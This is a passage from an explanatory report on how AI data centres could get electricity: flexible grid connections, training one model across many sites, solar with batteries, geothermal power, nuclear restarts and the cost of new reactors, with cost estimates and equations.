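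Owners still resist cutting or moving their demand, partly because their contracts with customers promise continuous service and penalise interruptions. In a building with several tenants, the landlord and tenants must also agree on who cuts their use and who gets paid. Norris and colleagues add that traditional demand response programmes, which pay customers to use less at peaks, have offered data centres too little to make up for the trouble. The same programmes do attract Bitcoin miners, and one mining company in Texas earned more from them in one month than it did from mining.

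Higher payments would probably not change this. Khanal and colleagues modelled PJM's grid in 2038 with 70% of data centre demand able to move or stop. This flexibility saved $5.40 per megawatt-hour of data centre demand, mostly by avoiding new gas plants. Even if Epoch AI's model data centre received the whole saving, it would get about $38 million a year, under 0.5% of its costs. In Khanal and colleagues' model, more coal plants also kept running in place of the new gas plants, and emissions rose by a third.

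For a data centre, the main benefit of flexible demand is an earlier grid connection. Camus Energy (2025), with encoord and Princeton University, studied six sites in one utility's area within PJM. It found that a 500 MW data centre could connect three to five years sooner if it covered its own needs at peak times, Canary Media reports. Grid power would be available in more than 99% of hours. Google sponsored the study, according to Latitude Media, and Camus and encoord sell software and would gain from such connections, but the modelling used real transmission data.

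Data centres can make this exchange through a non-firm connection, which is similar to SPP's interruptible service. In Britain, the grid operator can cut some or all of a non-firm customer's supply during faults or periods of high demand, usually without compensation. A data centre can also use firm power for users' requests and non-firm power for training. Texas gives large new users less choice, because a 2025 law requires them to install remote disconnection equipment and to cut demand in grid emergencies.

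A useful contract limits the depth, length and number of cuts to a data centre's power, and specifies how much warning the operator will get. These limits matter because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, giving up 0.25% of yearly energy could mean a single 22-hour outage or 175 hours at seven-eighths of full power. An operator could handle the 175 hours by slowing its chips, but a 22-hour outage would exhaust any ordinary battery. The operator then needs matching contracts with its own customers, such as ones that offer a lower price for work that can wait.

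Few utilities offer all this yet. Ostrovsky notes that if flexibility were easy, data centres would already be doing it. That is fair grounds for caution about the 76 GW figure, but until recently most data centres had little reason to try, because they could get firm power without a long wait.

### Training one model at many sites

Flexible connections still leave a problem for the largest training runs, which may need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Few places could supply that much to a single site, even outside periods of peak demand. A company could instead build smaller data centres where power is available and train one model across all of them.

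In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* set out a design for a 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites between Illinois, the Philadelphia area and Georgia. Each site would be next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity. A 4,800 km ring of optical fibre would connect the sites, which would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips in total. In 100 days, these chips could train a model with about 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

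The method is called data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of each batch of training data. It then works out how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The sites combine their results, update their copies and start the next batch. In Epoch AI's example, a batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process, and the exchange that follows takes:

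$$t = d \times 5\ \mu\text{s/km} + \frac{16N}{B}$$

The first term is the time light takes to travel through a fibre ring of length *d*, which is 24 milliseconds for 4,800 km. The second is the time it takes to send 16 bits for each of the model's *N* parameters over a link with capacity *B*. With 72 trillion parameters and 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) per second, that is about 190 milliseconds. The exchange therefore adds less than 5% to the time for each batch, or at most five days to the 100-day run.

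Each link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is under 0.5% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, excluding servers.

Power is the less certain part of the design. Epoch AI calculated each plant's unused capacity from its average output over a year, but many of these plants are meant to run when demand peaks. The plant with the most unused capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could because it runs only when local demand is very high. In those hours the grid needs the plant's output, so the data centre beside it would have to cut its demand or use batteries. A distributed training run could give that site a smaller share of each batch, but if many sites had to cut their demand during the same heatwave,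 the whole run would slow down.

Companies have already tried splitting training between locations on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link large sites in different regions. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need more than a few gigawatts, because every extra site needs its own permits and adds equipment that can fail. A single campus also suits any future training method that requires more communication between chips.

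Spreading a training run over many sites makes power easier to find, but one company still has to pay for millions of chips and a private network. Small developers can instead pool their computers over the ordinary internet. A home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, one hundred-millionth of the capacity of a link in the 10 GW design, so these developers need methods that exchange far less data. Epoch AI finds that such projects are growing about twentyfold a year but are unlikely to gather enough computing power for a leading model this decade.

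## Solar, batteries and geothermal power

A solar farm near Las Vegas can produce electricity for about $43 per MWh, less than a third of what Meta reportedly pays for on-site gas power in Ohio, but it produces nothing at night. *24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), estimates that adding enough panels and batteries to cover 95% of a constant demand raises the cost to about $113 per MWh. Of the extra $70, about $40 pays for batteries and $30 for more panels. The total is still below Meta's price, so solar's prospects depend mainly on whether it can be ready as soon as gas and keep the chips running through a cloudy week.

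### Why each new solar farm counts for less

Grid operators count only a plant's accredited capacity, the part of its maximum output that they can rely on when supply is tightest. They usually measure this by how much extra demand the grid could serve with the plant, at the same risk of a shortage. A solar farm's accredited capacity depends on how many other solar farms are on the grid, because they all produce at the same time of day.

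Suppose demand peaks at 100 GW at 5 pm, when solar farms produce half of their maximum, and is still 97 GW at 8 pm, after sunset. The first 6 GW of solar supplies 3 GW at 5 pm, which reduces the capacity needed from other plants from 100 GW to 97 GW. Another 6 GW doesn't reduce it further, because other plants still have to supply 97 GW at 8 pm.

Batteries can cover the evening, but they run into a similar problem. Suppose demand stays within 1 GW of its peak for one hour, within 2 GW for two hours, and so on. Lowering the peak by *x* GW then takes *x*²/2 GWh, the area of a triangle *x* GW high and *x* hours wide. A fleet of *N* GW of four-hour batteries holds 4*N* GWh, so it lowers the peak by:

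$$x = \min(N,\ \sqrt{8N})$$

The first 8 GW of four-hour batteries lower the peak by the full 8 GW. The next 8 GW lower it by only another 3.3 GW, for a total of 11.3 GW, because by then the peak is a plateau more than 11 hours long and a four-hour battery can't run at full power for that long. Eight-hour batteries would help until there were enough of them to flatten the longer peak too.

This is why Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add over 20 GW each of solar and batteries a year, yet barely 15 GW of accredited capacity from all sources. The rules also differ by region. PJM credits a plant with the capacity that one more plant of its kind would add, and MISO sets a separate value for each season. In some congested parts of Texas, planners count new solar as zero capacity.

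Existing batteries can contribute a lot even when adding another has little value. In California, solar farms with batteries met over 25% of demand between 7 and 9 pm in the first half of 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage unlocks the era of ‘anytime solar’*.

### Supplying 1 GW around the clock

A data centre without a grid connection has to supply its own power at every hour. *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), by the British energy think tank Ember, calculates how much solar and battery capacity that would take. On an average day in Las Vegas, 5 GW of panels produce enough energy for a constant 1 GW supply, and 17 GWh of batteries store what is needed for the night. With 6 GW of panels, the system delivers the full 1 GW in 97% of the hours in a year.

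Ember put the cost at $104 per MWh, using average world prices for 2024. The same system at the American prices that Dardour and colleagues give for 2025 would cost:

| Equipment | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, installed | 6 GW | $978 per kW | $5.9 billion |
| Batteries, installed | 17 GWh | $134 per kWh | $2.3 billion |
| Total | | | $8.2 billion |

The battery price is 30% below the $192 per kWh for a stand-alone system, because batteries beside a solar farm can share its construction crew and electrical works. At a 9% return over 20 years, with about $175 million a year for maintenance, the system costs $1.07 billion a year. It delivers about 8.5 million MWh a year, at a cost of about $126 per MWh. At a 7% return, the cost falls to $111 per MWh.

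The panels would cover about 25,000 acres, or 100 square kilometres. This estimate uses the figure of 4.17 acres per megawatt from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley. A data centre with 1 GW of IT power can draw 1.4 GW, and a system of that size would need 35,000 acres and cost $11.4 billion. An on-site gas plant costs about $5 billion, plus fuel.

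Electricity at $126 would cost Epoch AI's model data centre about $300 million a year more than grid power at the average price. That would add less than 4% to its total costs, so price alone would not rule solar out.

The state-owned company Masdar is developing the first system of this size in Abu Dhabi. It plans to combine 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries at Al Dhafra to supply a constant 1 GW. Dardour and colleagues estimate the cost at about $70 per MWh, based on $5.94 billion of investment and a 5% return. Cheap equipment and finance account for much of the difference from the American figure.

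### The last few percent

Cost rises slowly at first as the system covers more of the demand, then steeply. These are estimates for Las Vegas, including one that Volts, an energy newsletter, took from Ember's work:

| Share of a constant demand covered | Cost per MWh | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime output only | $41 | Ember |
| 60% | $65 | Volts, from Ember |
| 80% | Just under $80 | Dardour and colleagues |
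| About 93% | $100 | Dardour and colleagues |
| 95% | $113 | Dardour and colleagues |
| 97% | $104 | Ember |

Ember's cost estimate for 97% supply is lower than IRENA's for 95% because Ember used world prices rather than American ones. The percentages also measure different things. Ember counts the hours with full supply, while IRENA counts the energy supplied, so only IRENA gives half credit for an hour at half power.

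Averages hide how expensive the last units are. Going from 93% to 95% in IRENA's estimates raises the average cost from $100 to $113, but all of the increase pays for 2% of the demand. Each of those extra megawatt-hours costs:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 113 - 0.93 \times 100}{0.02} \approx \$720$$

Batteries alone become too expensive beyond about 86%, because cloudy days don't provide enough sun to fill them. Extra panels help, but much of the power they produce in good weather goes to waste.

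Clouds are a bigger obstacle than nights, as Ember's researchers explain in Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run ‘close to 24/365’* (2025). A battery sized for one night can recharge the next day, but one sized for a cloudy week may sit almost unused for months afterward. Newkirk and colleagues found that a site's worst five-day stretch predicts the cost of firm power far better than its yearly sunshine. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but firm power costs $210 per MWh at the Colorado site and $610 at the California one.

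Those prices are for full supply in 99% of hours. Meeting the same standard in West Texas costs $270 per MWh, more than twice Ember's figure for 97% in Las Vegas. The stricter target explains some of the gap. Newkirk and colleagues also size the system for the data centre's highest load plus a 5% margin, and include the cost of replacing all the batteries once.

The $270 figure is already based on an efficient design that sends direct current from the panels and batteries to the servers without converting it to alternating current. A conventional design would cost $330. Some of the protective equipment for the cheaper design is not yet on the market.

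Batteries are getting cheaper quickly. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that the installed cost of four-hour batteries fell by nearly 30% in 2025, to around $140 per kWh. Ember's *Batteries now cheap enough to deliver solar when it is needed* (2025) gives $125 per kWh for a full system in October 2025. Balkan Green Energy News reports that, at that price, storing half of a day's solar output for use at night brings the cost of solar power to $76 per MWh, though constant power would need more storage. In IRENA's projection, the cost of 95% coverage in Las Vegas falls to $77 per MWh by 2030 and $59 by 2035. Dardour and colleagues call this a scenario rather than a forecast and add that American solar costs have largely stalled since 2020.

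### Letting gas cover the cloudy weeks

A data centre can avoid the most expensive part of the curve by burning gas when the batteries run out. In late 2024, the think tank IFP judged solar and wind power "mostly unsuitable" for AI data centres because the supply is intermittent. That December, researchers from the payments company Stripe and two energy firms, Paces and Scale Microgrids, argued that solar with gas backup was already good enough. They found that a system with 44% solar cost nearly the same as gas alone, according to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024). A system with 90% solar cost $23 per MWh more than gas alone, or about $50 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided, they later wrote in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* (Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, 2025).

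Later work suggests that combining solar and batteries could work far beyond the American desert. In *Solar and batteries can power the world*, Brown (2026) calculates that they could supply 90% of a constant demand in the places where 80% of the world's people live. This would cost under €80 per MWh, including fuel for the other 10%, at the equipment prices Brown expects for 2030.

Using gas for only a tenth of the energy would also make permits easier to get. A 1 GW gas plant with good pollution controls would emit about 97 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year if its permit limited it to 10% of its maximum yearly output. That is well below the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review, but above the 25-ton threshold in Dallas and Houston.

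The backup doesn't solve the equipment shortage, however. In a cloudy week the gas plant may have to supply the whole site, so it needs nearly as many generators as a plant that runs all year. If the developer is waiting for those generators, adding solar won't let the data centre open sooner unless it can start without them. It might do so by slowing or pausing its work during power shortages. Many of Meta's own AI data centres already aim for only 99% availability and have no backup generators, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

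### Is solar faster than gas?

Newkirk and colleagues argue that solar's main advantage is speed. They assume that an off-grid solar and battery system takes two years to build. A gas turbine plant takes about four, including the wait for turbines, and a grid connection takes two and a half to five. To compare them, they add the value of the lost computing to the cost of power:

$$\text{speed-adjusted cost} = \frac{\text{cost of power} + \text{rent lost before opening}}{\text{electricity delivered}}$$

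All three quantities are totals over the life of the project, with later years discounted. The lost rent is $2.40 per chip-hour, the market price for an Nvidia H100 chip. For 100,000 chips, that is $2.1 billion a year. The same data centre would use about 0.9 million MWh a year, so paying $270 per MWh instead of the average grid price would add about $170 million a year to its costs. The rent from opening a year earlier would therefore cover the extra cost of electricity for more than a decade.

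On this measure, solar was the cheapest option in 85% of American locations and the grid in the other 15%. When gas plants took only three years, solar's share fell to about 55%, and gas was cheapest in 35%, mainly in cloudier regions such as the upper Midwest and the Pacific Northwest.

These results count all the lost rent as a cost, but a company that can postpone buying its chips loses only the profit. Based on the earlier revenue and cost estimates for a gigawatt of AI computing, profit is 15% to 30% of revenue, or $0.36 to $0.72 per chip-hour. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, solar beats waiting for the grid at the median location only if a chip-hour is worth at least $1.61. A company that can delay its purchase would therefore do better to wait at more than half of the locations.

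The study also leaves out piston engines and fuel cells, which many builders now buy instead of turbines. New engines arrive in 15 to 24 months, so solar is little or no faster to build unless permits or pipelines delay the gas plant. Without a speed advantage, 99% solar is more expensive than large gas plants in most of the country, according to the study's own figures.

| On-site power | Cost per MWh | Time to build |
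|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, 95% of energy, Las Vegas | $113 | 1–2 years after permits |
| Solar and batteries, 99% of hours, West Texas | $270 | 2 years |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | $114 | About 4 years, including the wait for turbines |
| Smaller gas plants, as in Meta's reported contract | $140–160 | 15–24 months for engines to arrive |

The $114 figure comes from Curcio's *Beyond the Grid* (2026), which compares nine on-site technologies. The gas plant generates power at $47 per MWh, and the rest is the cost of making a complete site work. Curcio finds that grid power is cheaper than all nine. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) also concludes that an on-site combined-cycle plant outperforms solar with batteries. Neither comparison gives much weight to solar opening sooner, which is where Newkirk and colleagues disagree.

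One small project offers some evidence that solar can be built quickly. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that the cloud company Crusoe and its partners built an off-grid data centre powered by solar and batteries in about four months. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, and the companies are expanding it from 4 computing modules to 24. Its batteries came from a recycling company, and a campus thousands of times larger would need far more land and new equipment.

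### How fast solar could grow

Factories can supply solar panels and batteries in much larger quantities than gas turbines. The world added 670 GW of solar and wind power in 2025, according to Dardour and colleagues. Carbon Brief says battery factories can already make more than customers buy. The consultancy McKinsey reports that American developers built 35 GW of large solar farms in 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect less than 10 GW of new gas plants on the American grid in each of 2026 and 2027.

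Supplying 1 GW of constant power takes 6 GW of solar panels. At that ratio, all the large American solar farms built in 2025 could have supplied about 6 GW around the clock, while SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW of new data centres in 2026. Supplying 50 GW, half of what American AI might need by 2030, would take 300 GW of panels, 850 GWh of batteries and about 1.25 million acres.

The researchers from Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids identified sites in the American Southwest with enough land for 1,200 GW of off-grid systems. Buying the land would hardly affect the price of power, according to Newkirk and colleagues. But they assume that a developer can get the land without delay, and a single owner's refusal or a long environmental review could use up the year the developer hoped to save. This risk is greater for solar than for gas because solar needs much more land.

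Winter restricts where solar can be the main supply. The system that covers 97% of hours in Las Vegas would cover only 62% in Birmingham, England, where winter days are short and often cloudy. Batteries are too expensive to use for storing summer power until December. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes making hydrogen from surplus summer power and storing it in underground salt caverns, which would limit sites to places with suitable salt deposits.

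Wind can fill some of the gap, since it often blows at night and in winter. Wind alone is no easier than solar to turn into a constant supply, because the air can stay still for several days. Dardour and colleagues estimate that wind power in Oliver County, North Dakota, costs $42 per MWh without backup and $110 with enough batteries and extra turbines to cover 95% of a constant demand. Combining wind with solar works much better. At a windy site in Namibia, replacing the extra turbines with solar panels cut the cost of 95% coverage from $95 to $60 per MWh. In Britain, days with little wind and little sun make up only about 2% of the year, according to Ember research that IRENA cites.

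Tariffs and tax rules make American systems more expensive. McKinsey puts the cost of 95% firm solar at $110 per MWh in the United States and $50 in China, at sites with similar sunshine. Higher costs for batteries and extra panels explain roughly three-quarters of the gap, and tariffs matter because Chinese companies make most of the world's batteries. At Dardour and colleagues' Chinese prices, the panels and batteries for a constant 1 GW would cost about $3.9 billion instead of $8.2 billion.

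American tax credits last longer for batteries than for solar panels, which favours solar farms with storage over those without. But panels account for over 70% of the equipment cost in the 1 GW example, so losing their credit would add more to the cost than the battery credit would save. An AI company could afford the increase, but other electricity customers might not. If they bought less solar power, the industry could shrink, leaving fewer crews and developers to build for data centres.

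### Enhanced geothermal power

Geothermal plants use heat from underground, so they can run at any hour and in any weather. Conventional ones need a place where hot water already flows through cracks in the rock. Enhanced geothermal systems create the cracks, so companies can use hot rock that is dry or has few natural cracks.

The methods come from the oil and gas industry, explains JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers. A crew drills down to hot rock and then continues horizontally. It then pumps in water at high pressure to fracture the rock between neighbouring wells. Once the plant is running, cold water goes down one well, picks up heat as it moves through the fractures and comes up another. At the surface, the hot water typically boils a second fluid, whose vapour drives a turbine. The water then goes back underground.

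The electric power from one production well is roughly:

$$P = m \times c \times \Delta T \times \eta$$

Here *m* is the flow of water, *c* is the heat that a kilogram of water gives up per degree, Δ*T* is how far the plant cools the water, and *η* is the share of the heat that becomes electricity. With 100 kg per second, 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, 120 degrees of cooling and an efficiency of 15%, a well produces about 7.6 MW. A constant gigawatt would take over 130 such wells, plus others to return the water. Hotter rock reduces the number because it raises both the heat in each kilogram of water and the efficiency. The rock cools gradually as the plant removes heat, so the owner may have to drill new wells.

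Fervo Energy, the leading American developer, runs a 3.5 MW pilot in Nevada that helps supply data centres. Its first large plant is Cape Station in Beaver County, Utah. Fervo says that by September 2024 it had drilled 15 wells there in a year and completed a 30-day flow test. In June 2026, the company told investors that the plant was on track to produce its first power in the fourth quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Fervo Energy Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Fervo expects the plant to reach about 100 MW in early 2027 and to add 400 MW by 2028.

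Fervo's finance chief told S&P Global that the first phase costs $7,000 per kilowatt and the second $5,500. At a 9% return over 20 years, and with the plant running 90% of the time, the investment comes to $97 per MWh for the first phase and $76 for the second, excluding running costs. The investment in the solar and battery example comes to $105 on the same terms. If Fervo meets its second-phase target, its firm power would therefore be cheaper than solar and batteries can provide in Las Vegas today, and it would use much less land.

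Investors seem to find this believable. Fervo raised about $2.2 billion when it listed its shares in May 2026, at a valuation of more than $10 billion (Blum, 2026, *The earth beneath your feet just minted a $10 billion company*). It also borrowed $421 million for Cape Station on terms that lenders rarely accept for the first plant of its kind. If the project fails, they can claim only the project, not Fervo's other assets. But the cost figures are Fervo's own, and nobody has yet run an enhanced geothermal plant of this size for years to see how fast the rock cools.

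Geothermal power will arrive too late and in too small a quantity to help AI much before 2030. Cape Station will have taken about three years from its first big drilling campaign to its first power, longer than a solar farm or a piston-engine plant takes. Fervo Energy has also sold all of the plant's planned 500 MW to Southern California Edison, Shell and local electricity buyers. Even if AI companies could use all of it, it would supply only 0.5% of the 100 GW they might need in the United States by 2030.

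Growth after that depends on how quickly the industry can repeat the project. The Cape Station site alone has permission for up to 2 GW, according to Fervo Energy (2025). If enhanced geothermal capacity started at 500 MW in 2028 and doubled every two years, it would reach 1 GW in 2030 and nearly 6 GW in 2035. If it doubled every year, it would reach 2 GW in 2030 and 64 GW in 2035. The faster path would require enough drilling rigs, turbines and suitable rock to add over 30 GW in 2035 alone, so growth closer to the slower path is more likely unless costs keep falling to well below those of Cape Station's second phase.

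## Nuclear power: restarts, new reactors and fusion

American nuclear plants run more than 90% of the time, in any weather and on little land, so they suit data centres as well as any clean source does. But new ones take a long time to build. Until the early 2030s, almost all new US nuclear power will come from restarting closed reactors and upgrading working ones. That will probably add 2 to 3 GW by 2030, when Ostrovsky thinks American AI could need 100 GW.

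A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus breaks apart and releases heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor is critical when each split causes, on average, exactly one more, so the reaction sustains itself. The heat boils water, and the steam drives a turbine. Fuel costs little compared with the plant itself, so owners run their reactors at full power whenever they can.

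### Buying power from plants that already run

A technology company can get nuclear power soonest by buying it from a working plant. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania until 2042. Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois, about 1,100 MW, for 20 years from mid-2027.

These contracts add no supply. If Amazon uses its 1,920 MW in new data centres, demand in PJM's region rises by that amount while accredited supply stays the same, so other customers need 1,920 MW from elsewhere. A contract can still preserve supply if the plant would otherwise have closed. Clinton's owner nearly shut it in 2017, and the state subsidy that has supported it since ends in 2027, when Meta's payments begin. At today's electricity prices, though, the plant would probably have stayed open without the contract.

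Announcements often combine old and new supply in one figure. In January 2026 Meta announced nuclear deals for up to 6.6 GW by 2035. About 2.2 GW of that comes from two working plants in Ohio, and 0.4 GW would come from upgrades. The remaining 4 GW depends on reactors from TerraPower and Oklo, neither of which has ever run a commercial plant.

### Upgrading working reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, limits how much heat each one may produce. With more precise instruments, an owner can run a reactor closer to the limit and gain up to 2% more power. Larger upgrades, known as uprates, can add as much as 20%, but the owner must show that the reactor is safe at the higher power and often has to replace turbines, pumps and transformers. Crews do much of this work while the reactor is shut down for refuelling, which happens every 18 to 24 months.

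Google and Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, have agreed to a $4.3 billion deal to add 890 MW by upgrading existing reactors, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. If all the money pays for the upgrades, they cost about $4,800 per kilowatt. At a 9% return over 20 years, that comes to $66 per MWh before fuel and running costs, so upgrades are among the cheapest sources of new firm power. The federal government has also offered Constellation a conditional $5 billion loan for work on 15 reactors in three states, according to Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates*.

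The supply from upgrades is limited, however, because owners have already upgraded most American reactors at least once. It also arrives gradually, with the last upgrade in Meta's January deals due in 2034.

### Restarting closed plants

Three American plants that closed between 2019 and 2022 are preparing to reopen. Together they would supply 2.25 GW, and the Department of Energy is lending their owners up to $4.4 billion, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). All three closed before their licences ran out, mainly because their electricity was too expensive to compete. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began.

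To restart a closed reactor, the owner has to rehire and retrain operators, inspect and repair equipment that has sat idle for years, buy fuel and persuade the NRC to restore the operating licence. This costs far less than building a new plant. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* puts the cost of a restart at about $1.6 billion, which matches Constellation's budget for reopening the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. That is $1,900 per kilowatt, or $26 per MWh on the same terms as the upgrades. Running the plant might cost another $30 per MWh.

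Palisades, an 805 MW plant in Michigan, is the closest to reopening. Its owner, Holtec, first aimed for the end of 2025. It began loading fuel in August 2026 but stopped in September when a fuel assembly tipped over inside the reactor. Engineers built a machine to retrieve it within two weeks. By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place and the reactor vessel was closed, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to finish its tests, bring the coolant up to working temperature and pressure, start the chain reaction, connect the generator and raise the power in stages. Combs (2026), in *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*, reported that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, expected a restart in 2026. One month is little time for all this, so early 2027 looks more likely. Rural electricity cooperatives have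 contracted for the power, so Palisades will help AI only by adding to the general supply.

Crane is due in 2027 and would supply 835 MW under a 20-year contract with Microsoft. The NRC finished its environmental review in September (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026), but Constellation also needs an exemption and three licence changes. In June FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights to Crane from a plant it owns in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). The third plant, Duane Arnold in Iowa, would supply 615 MW, mostly to Google, from early 2029. It received a federal loan of up to $1.9 billion in September (Proctor, *DOE Closes $1.9-Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*, 2026).

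Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the owners are not spending enough on safety. Engineers designed most American plants to withstand the natural disasters of the 1970s and 1980s, and extreme weather has become worse since. Duane Arnold closed two months early in 2020 because a storm damaged it. Lyman accepts that the plants could run again with enough money and strict standards, so his argument supports slower and costlier restarts rather than no restarts.

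Restarts can't grow much beyond these three, because owners have dismantled most of the other closed American reactors too far to revive them.

### Why new reactors are so expensive

Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are the only reactors that an American company has started and finished building this century. Their owners expected to pay about $14 billion and open them in 2016 and 2017, but paid about $35 billion, including interest, and opened them in 2023 and 2024. Each reactor supplies about 1.1 GW, so the cost was roughly $15,700 per kilowatt, compared with $5,500 to $7,000 for Fervo's geothermal plant.

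Delay raises the cost even when it requires no extra work, because investors expect a return on money spent years before the plant earns anything. The usual starting point is the overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if a company could build it in one night and pay no interest. If the company spends that sum evenly over the construction period, the cost on opening day is:

$$K = C \times \frac{(1+r)^T - 1}{rT}$$

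Here *C* is the overnight cost, *r* is the yearly return and *T* is the construction time in years. With an overnight cost of $10 billion and a return of 9%, a plant that takes five years to build costs $12 billion by the time it opens. The same plant costs $15.2 billion if it takes ten years.

At a 9% return over 40 years, Vogtle's electricity would cost about $210 per MWh, including $30 for fuel and running costs. A regulated utility can borrow more cheaply than that, so Georgia's customers pay less. But an AI company could afford the full price. Electricity at that price would cost Epoch AI's model data centre about $900 million a year more than average grid power, or 11% of the data centre's total costs.

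So the price of nuclear electricity is less of an obstacle than the risk of building the plant. Most technology companies have signed contracts to pay for each megawatt-hour after delivery. These contracts help developers borrow money, but if a plant costs twice as much as planned, the developer or its lenders bear the loss. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina, the other American project that used Vogtle's design, spent about $9 billion before abandoning two unfinished reactors in 2017.

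### The bet on the tenth reactor

Reactor developers argue that costs will fall with repetition. Crews make fewer mistakes, suppliers keep their tools and workers, and engineers stop changing the drawings. A learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time the number of units doubles. With a learning rate *L*, the *n*th unit costs:

$$C_n = C_1 \times n^{\log_2(1-L)}$$

The table starts from a first unit at $10,000 per kilowatt.

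| Learning rate | Second unit | Fourth unit | Tenth unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9,500 | $9,000 | $8,400 |
| 10% | $9,000 | $8,100 | $7,000 |
| 20% | $8,000 | $6,400 | $4,800 |

If each doubling of the number of reactors built cuts the cost per reactor by 10%, the first ten cost an average of $8,000 per kilowatt, a fifth less than the first one's $10,000. Later buyers get most of the savings, so every utility would rather order the tenth reactor than the first.

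Vogtle offers some evidence that builders can cut costs with experience. Federal officials said that its second new reactor cost 20% to 30% less than its first. But no other American company had ordered the same design, so the crews dispersed and took much of what they had learned with them. South Korea's reactors became cheaper as it built more of them, while costs in France rose, partly because it kept moving to larger, more complicated designs. Savings seem to depend on building the same design repeatedly without long gaps.

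The case for small modular reactors, usually under about 300 MW each, is that costs may fall faster with repeated production in factories than with construction on site. But small reactors start out more expensive per kilowatt. By an engineering rule of thumb, a plant's cost rises with its size to the power of 0.6, since a reactor three times as large doesn't need three control rooms or three times as much fencing. On that rule, a 300 MW reactor costs about 60% more per kilowatt than a 1,000 MW one. If costs fell 10% with each doubling of the number built, the small design would need 24 units to make up the difference, even if the large one never became cheaper. If they fell 20%, it would need only five.

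NuScale, an American company, was the first to get NRC approval for a small reactor design. Its first customers, a group of towns and cooperatives in Utah and nearby states, planned a 462 MW plant with six reactors. Between 2020 and 2023 the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the target price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per MWh even after federal subsidies. The group cancelled the plant in November 2023, before construction started, because too few towns wanted the power.

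That estimate is $20,000 per kilowatt, more than Vogtle. To reach $10,000 through repetition alone, NuScale would have needed to build about 100 such plants at a 10% learning rate, or nine at 20%. Whether factory production would make reactors cheaper therefore depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody has measured because no Western company has yet built a series of small power reactors.

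The first real test is in Ontario, where the government approved four 300 MW reactors at Darlington in 2025 for C$20.9 billion, or roughly US$12,500 per kilowatt. The first reactor is budgeted at C$6.1 billion, the other three at an average of C$4.4 billion, and shared equipment at C$1.6 billion. That budget implies a learning rate of about 20%, which matches the optimistic row of the table. The first reactor is due around 2030, so evidence on the fourth's cost is unlikely before the mid-2030s.

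### Large new reactors

The United States government has centred its nuclear policy on large reactors and wants ten under construction by 2030. Most would use the same design as Vogtle, the Westinghouse AP1000. The NRC has renewed the design's certification, incorporating lessons from earlier projects, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026).

In June the Department of Energy conditionally offered $17.5 billion in loans for reactor parts that take years to arrive, such as pressure vessels, turbines and generators. Only a few factories in the world can forge the largest pieces. The loans would cover parts for ten reactors at five sites, and the partners at each site would first have to commit $1 billion of their own. World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026) reports that Westinghouse has letters of intent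 with seven possible partners, though such letters don't oblige anyone to build.

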